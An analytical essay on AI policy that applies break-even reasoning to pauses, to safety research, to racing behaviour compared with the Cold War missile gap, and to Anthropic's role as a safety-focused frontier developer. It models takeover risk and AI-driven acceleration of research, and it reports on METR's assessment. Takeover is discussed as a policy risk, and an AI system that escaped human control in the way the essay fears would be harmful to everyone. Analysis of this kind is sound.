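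The amount a lab learns is its rate of learning multiplied by the time it has, so the more it has of one, the more it learns from an increase in the other. However, once one of them has removed most of the danger, the other has little left to remove. The first effect is stronger when research is weak and the danger is high, and the second is stronger when research is already very effective.

The two-scenario example included only the second effect, because the research helped only in the hard scenario. If the easier scenario is easier because researchers have more time, the same research should do more good there. Suppose it raises the value of the hard scenario by 0.05 and that of the easier one by 0.08. The product of the small changes is −0.04 × (0.05 − 0.08) = +0.0012, so doing both projects gains slightly more than the sum of their separate gains. The product is positive if the research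 does more good in the futures that the campaign creates than in the ones it prevents, and negative if it does less.

Someone who uses leverage weighting and takes an 18-month takeoff as given may therefore misjudge the value of the research as well as that of the pause. At half the fitted productivity, doubling productivity appears to add 19 points, but it would add 41 if a pause happens. At the fitted productivity, doubling appears to add 43 points but would add 34 with a pause. Researchers therefore need some idea of how likely a slowdown is, even if they can't influence it.

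The table gives campaigners a reason to care about what companies do during a slowdown. A rule that delays AI by a year without requiring safety research could achieve much less than one that moves the freed computing power to that research.

### Pausing early or late

In Gan's main scenario, the best time to pause is at the very start, because knowledge gained early protects the lab through the whole takeoff and waiting is relatively safe when the first model isn't very dangerous. Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing makes much the same comparison between the safety gained by waiting and the danger of waiting, but it often favors a later pause. One reason is that stronger models may make safety research more productive, which is also the reason Larsen and colleagues gave for valuing "end time". The AI Futures Project makes the same point and counts it against rules that add most of their delay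 early in the takeoff.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* tests this argument for a 12-month pause in which capability research's share goes to safety. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff, the best starting date doesn't change. If half of early knowledge fades, the best date moves only to month 2.1. If both happen, the best date is month 9.2, but waiting until then lowers the chance of takeover only from 30% to 27%.

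That gain is small, and waiting for it is risky. In Gan's scenario, capability rises through the upper half of its range in the last three months, which also contain three-quarters of the danger. A government that planned to pause late and took a few months to act could miss its chance. Gan assumes that the danger is concentrated at the end, and a slower or steadier takeoff would allow more room for error.

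Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, makes a related argument against rules that halt development only when outside auditors reject a company's case that its model is safe. He compares this to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, with brakes that may be weaker than expected. He also thinks nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe, so commercial pressure would probably get dangerous models approved. He would start now with simpler limits, such as barring companies from using models less than six months old for AI research. In August, the AI Futures Project had called a cap on assessed risk its best guess at the ideal regime, but warned that it would need preparation and might be hard to carry out well. Westover's post, on the group's blog, gives those difficulties much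 more weight.

The time available for any pause also depends on rivals. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study developers who choose their pace in a race, with a safety threshold set from outside. Gan's two papers model a single lab and represent its rival with a fixed 12-month limit on delay. If that limit were four months, the takeoff could last at most 22 months instead of 30, and safety research would have to be at least 0.78 times (17.2 / 22) as productive as the fitted level for any policy to fulfill both promises.

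## Preparing for a race and making it more likely

A model with a fixed 12-month limit on delay treats a rival's speed as fixed. But rivals watch each other, and one side's preparations for a race can make the other side go faster. Leverage weighting counts what the preparations would achieve if a race happens, but leaves out any increase they cause in the chance of a race.

In Jeffrey's disarmament example, the omitted effect was a benefit, because the weapons made war less likely. But in one version of the original two-scenario example, the omitted effect was that the research also sped up AI development, which cancelled nearly all of its benefit.

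### How much improvement pays for a point of probability

At that example's exchange rate of 1.25, each point that an action adds to the hard scenario's probability has to bring at least 1.25 points of improvement within the scenario. This is exact only for small changes. When the hard scenario becomes more likely, an improvement within it helps in more futures, so a large increase costs somewhat less per point. If Δp is the increase and g is the improvement, the action breaks even when

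(p + Δp)·g = Δp·(V_E − V_H)

| Points added to p | Improvement needed, at 1.25 per point | Improvement needed, exactly | Share of the value gap closed | Score under leverage weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.22 | 2.4% | 0.005 |
| 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 9% | 0.018 |
| 10 | 12.5 | 10 | 20% | 0.040 |
| 20 | 25 | 16.7 | 33% | 0.067 |

An action that just breaks even does no good overall, but the more danger it creates, the higher it scores. The break-even action in the last row scores more than three times as high as the original research project, which did some good.

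The column of shares gives a version of the test that is easier to use. An action that raises the hard scenario's probability from p to p′ has to close a share of the value gap equal to

1 − p / p′

Doubling the chance of the hard scenario is therefore acceptable only if the action also closes half the gap. Nobody has to agree on values such as 0.30 and 0.80 to apply this, which helps with real cases. (It assumes that the action leaves the easier scenario as it was. A benefit there would lower the bar, and a cost there would raise it.)

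### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, and in October it launched the first satellite. Many Americans came to believe the Soviets would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on this "missile gap" in 1960, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting about his missiles.

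The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* explains that the gap was a forecast, based on comparing the missiles the United States had already planned with the number analysts thought the Soviet Union would have. In a February 1960 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, later published by the State Department, intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 35 ICBMs on launchers in mid-1960 and 140 to 200 in mid-1961.

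Some analysts soon had doubts. In April 1960 a group that had studied the evidence on launch sites reported only one in operation, at Tyuratam. The agencies then re-examined the evidence, extensively by their own account, in *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*.

Photographs from the Corona satellites settled the matter. Susan Schultz writes in *National Reconnaissance* (2012) that the satellites gave the United States an exact count of Soviet ballistic missiles. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 ICBM launchers, in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*. Their forecast for that summer had been about 6 to 20 times too high, but the new information strongly supported their existing estimate of medium-range missiles.

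### What the fear caused

An overestimate of Soviet missiles doesn't by itself explain the American build-up. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, found no ICBM launchers in the Corona photographs he examined in January 1961, according to the encyclopedia article *Missile gap*. In February he said there was no evidence of a large Soviet effort to build ICBMs. In March, Kennedy still asked Congress for ten more submarines carrying Polaris missiles, for a total of 29, and for double the capacity to build Minuteman ICBMs.

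The build-up continued after the September estimate. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles, 54 larger Titan II missiles and 41 submarines carrying 656 missiles between them.

Some of this would have happened without any talk of a gap. President Eisenhower's administration had begun the Polaris and Minuteman programs and already planned 19 of the submarines. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) says the intelligence estimates contributed to the crisis but didn't cause it. It puts more weight on the Soviet surge in missiles and space flight, which influenced analysts, officials, legislators and the public. The agency was assessing its own forecasts and had an interest in that conclusion, but the dates support it.

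McNamara gave a different reason for the build-up in a speech in September 1967. In 1961, he said, he had no evidence that the Soviet Union planned a massive build-up, but it had the factories and technology for one, so the United States insured itself by building first. He said the United States wouldn't have needed such a large arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. He also thought the Soviet build-up then under way was partly a reaction to the American one.

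His reasoning in 1961 resembles leverage weighting. More American missiles would matter most if the Soviet Union built hundreds, so he prepared for that possibility even though he had no evidence that it would. In 1967 he also took the probability shift into account.

The Soviet Union responded in two stages. In 1962 Khrushchev sent medium-range missiles to Cuba, which would have been a quick way to make up for his shortage of ICBMs. After that attempt failed, the Soviet Union increased its ICBMs from about 200 in 1964 to more than 1,500 in 1972.

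How much of that increase the American build-up caused is still disputed. The timing fits McNamara's account, since the main Soviet expansion followed the American one. But the Soviet Union kept adding ICBMs for years after the United States stopped at 1,054, which suggests that its leaders had reasons of their own. Humiliation over Cuba was probably one, and they also had a powerful arms industry and a growing quarrel with China.

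The dispute matters because it changes how much good the American missiles had to do to break even. Suppose the chance of a large Soviet build-up was 60% without the American one and 80% with it. The missiles then had to improve the outcome of an arms race by a quarter of the difference in value between a world without a race and a world with one. If the chance rose from 90% to 95%, they had to improve it by about a twentieth of that difference. People who think the Soviet Union would have raced regardless can therefore defend the build-up even if it did only a little good.

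Evidence about that benefit is also thin. The Cuban missile crisis may be the case where American nuclear superiority was most likely to help, since the United States had many more long-range weapons than the Soviet Union. McNamara and five other former officials wrote in 1982 that nuclear superiority had not been a critical factor in the outcome, and gave more credit to American conventional forces in the Caribbean. Others think Khrushchev backed down partly because he knew how far behind he was.

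A planner looking back from 1970 could easily have missed all this, because the outcome would have looked the same whether the race was always coming or the preparation had helped cause it. The Soviet Union had more than a thousand ICBMs by then, so preparing for a race would have seemed wise either way.

### How much arms control recovered

In 1972 the two countries agreed to freeze their numbers of long-range missile launchers and to limit missile defenses. Each side relied largely on satellites to check the other's compliance, and satellites had also shown the United States that there was no missile gap. The freeze didn't cover the number of warheads on each missile, and both sides kept adding warheads for years. Large cuts in long-range weapons came only with the treaty of 1991. The world's stockpile of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000.

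Arms control therefore recovered part of the value lost in the race, after 30 years in which a single mistake could have killed hundreds of millions of people. This makes the value gap smaller than if the race had been irreversible. AI takeover is irreversible by definition, so no one could negotiate cuts after an AI race that ended in takeover.

### A careful company at the frontier

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and presented it as a company focused on safety. It has since become one of the leading AI developers. In a passage quoted by the Hacker News commenter kouteiheika, Anthropic acknowledges that it is building what may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history and calls this "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

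Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, states that the company's legal purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Amodei argues that a responsible company at the frontier raises standards for the rest of the industry, which he calls a "race to the top". He made this argument in October 2026 in reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had asked why anyone should trust the company after it secretly circulated draft legislation. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026) summarizes the exchange.

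Anthropic's argument concerns what happens if powerful AI arrives, and it assumes that powerful AI is coming regardless. Even if someone will eventually build it, a company could still affect when it arrives. If the hard scenario is early arrival, a company could make that scenario more likely by building powerful AI sooner.

Anthropic has taken this effect into account before. It trained its first Claude model in 2022 but didn't release one until March 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT. It also wrote in 2023 that it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, because it didn't want to speed up progress.

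Anthropic now depends much more on speed. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as putting recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, at the core of the business plan. Anthropic claims in the filing that it will lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz also concludes that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever others do, but will accept Amodei's other pacing proposals only if they apply to the whole industry.

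### The critics' case

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and others published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. According to the statement, Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". The statement also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. More than 1,000 people signed it within a week, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

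Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports the organizers' more specific charges, including that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous. This charge matters for the break-even test because a careful company does the most good in a hard scenario if it will stop when a careless one wouldn't. A weaker commitment to stop therefore makes the expected improvement smaller.

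One reply, from Anthropic's general argument, is that a company that stops alone leaves the frontier to developers who care less about safety. Anthropic's leaders have also supported slowing everyone down. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'* reports that Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan backed the AI workers' call for ways of slowing frontier AI. But a company can sincerely want a treaty and still speed up the race while there isn't one.

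The statement is weak evidence that Anthropic has made early arrival more likely. The signatories include Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and many safety researchers who want to stop building it. They can agree that Anthropic shouldn't be trusted with so much power without agreeing on what AI development would look like if the company didn't exist.

In an open letter in October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, had gone further and asked researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier companies (Bengio, 2026). He grants that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thinks safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the main goal of releasing the next model. He has an interest in the matter, since he wants people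 to join efforts such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI.

Bengio quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, describing colleagues who "have accepted that the whole race is happening" and try to make their own work as safe as possible. Someone who used leverage weighting and treated the chance of a race as fixed would behave the same way. Fortune (2026) reports that Coxon also said Anthropic and OpenAI were more focused on beating each other and their foreign competitors than on safety.

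Even if the company fails the break-even test, an individual employee may pass it. Suppose Anthropic's existence adds four percentage points to the chance of early arrival. One employee out of thousands can't remove those four points by resigning, because the company would carry on. An employee who tests models for dangerous behavior may hardly affect the company's speed, and if everyone who did that job left, the company could go just as fast with fewer checks. An employee whose work speeds up training has a weaker case for staying.

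Bengio's appeal would have more effect if many people acted on it together. The company would then lose knowledge that is hard to replace, and politicians would notice. Whether that does good depends partly on who leaves and where they go. If engineers moved to a less careful rival, AI development might continue at the same speed with a less careful company in the lead.

### Twice as fast as its own past

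METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed outside evidence on Anthropic's speed. METR's staff worked at the company for 11 weeks, studying internal data on models, computing power, headcount and AI use, and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

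Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's estimate, which is based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, those scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the result was 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

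*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. They tentatively estimate that help from AI accounts for about 80% of it, and they found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration set in its own safety policy. A few days later, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

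These findings raise a forecaster's probability of early arrival because they are evidence about how fast AI is advancing. They don't show how much of the risk Anthropic causes, because METR compared the company with its own past. The break-even test requires a comparison with a world in which Anthropic doesn't exist or goes more slowly.

The next table illustrates the difference with invented figures. In every row, Anthropic automates AI research in 12 months and its nearest rival would do so in 14.

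| What Anthropic does to its rival | When the rival would get there without Anthropic | Anthropic's effect on the first arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 months | 2 months earlier |
| Speeds it up through competition and copied methods | 20 months | 8 months earlier |
| Takes staff and chips that the rival would have used | 11 months | 1 month later |

METR would have found the same doubling in all three cases. If Anthropic has no effect on its rivals, it can bring the first arrival forward by at most the length of its lead, however fast it goes. Its effect is larger only if it also speeds up other companies.

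Anthropic's redactions are slight evidence that preparing for a race could make one more likely. The company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and said it aimed to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks its methods would help rivals if those methods leaked. Keeping them secret limits this, though departing staff take some knowledge with them and competitors can study the models Anthropic sells.

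Anthropic's spending could make a race more or less likely. Its share sale raised more than $81 billion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks, and Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Spending on that scale encourages suppliers to build more chips and data centers. But while chips are scarce, some of the chips Anthropic buys would otherwise have gone to its competitors.

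### What a careful leader would have to achieve

The test also depends on how much better a hard scenario goes because a careful company is at the frontier. As a rough guide, Lifland's figures put takeover risk 15 percentage points lower if the leading company slows down alone than if it races at nearly full speed. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of being the leader when it matters, and would slow down when others wouldn't, its presence lowers takeover risk in the hard scenario by about 5 points on average. In the two-scenario example, an improvement of that size offsets an increase of up to 4.4 points in the hard scenario's probability.

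Getting the full 15 points depends on the company spending its lead on safety. The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining gained only two or three days. If Anthropic would achieve half of the 15 points when in the lead, it could justify adding only about 2.1 points to the chance of early arrival. If it would race like everyone else, it could not justify any increase on these grounds, and the case would rest on its influence over other companies and its safety research.

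There is some evidence for that influence. Anthropic published a policy tying safeguards to dangerous capabilities in September 2023, and OpenAI published its own framework three months later. That framework was part of the reason for OpenAI's pause in August 2026. Amodei's race to the top should produce this kind of result. Anthropic can't take all the credit, since METR and others had been promoting such policies to several companies.

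Companies can also follow one another toward weaker standards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. It gave three companies failing marks for safety. OpenAI now leads the index's risk assessment category, so a company can do well on at least that part of safety without Anthropic's reputation.

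Safety research done at the frontier may be the best argument for such a company, because other developers can use the results. The research could also help in easier scenarios, so it needs to achieve less in hard ones to justify the company. But outside researchers can do much of this work if companies give them access to models, so Anthropic should get credit only for what its position at the frontier adds.

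None of this gives a reliable estimate of how much the company brings arrival forward or how much it improves early arrival. Its defenders need to show that it brings arrival forward very little or improves early arrival a lot. Its critics need to show the opposite, and saying that it is racing isn't enough. A public commitment to stop under stated conditions, even if rivals continue, would make the improvement easier to believe in and, if the company kept it, would limit how much it could speed up the race.

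### Racing China

American companies argue that China must not reach self-improving AI first, and each also argues that it must beat its American competitors. Bengio rejects both arguments because he thinks no country or company is ready to build such systems safely. If he is right, winning the race does nothing to prevent AI takeover, so anything that makes the race more likely is harmful. Someone who fears a Chinese victory more than AI takeover will see much more benefit in being ahead.

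If American efforts to win raise the chance of an all-out race from 50% to 70%, then to break even they must improve the outcome of a race by about 29% of the difference in value between racing and not racing. Before assuming that China would race just as fast anyway, American officials should consider how much of China's progress depends on American progress. To the extent that China copies American models and methods, a faster American program also speeds up the Chinese one.

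Trump's agreement with Xi on AI dangers shows that race rhetoric doesn't make cooperation impossible. Bengio cites a less hopeful precedent, the 1946 American plan to put atomic weapons under international control, which failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first.

The missile gap suggests checking how fast the other side is moving before trying to outpace it. That is harder with AI than it was with missiles, because a satellite photo of a data center doesn't show whether the chips inside are serving customers or training a more powerful model.
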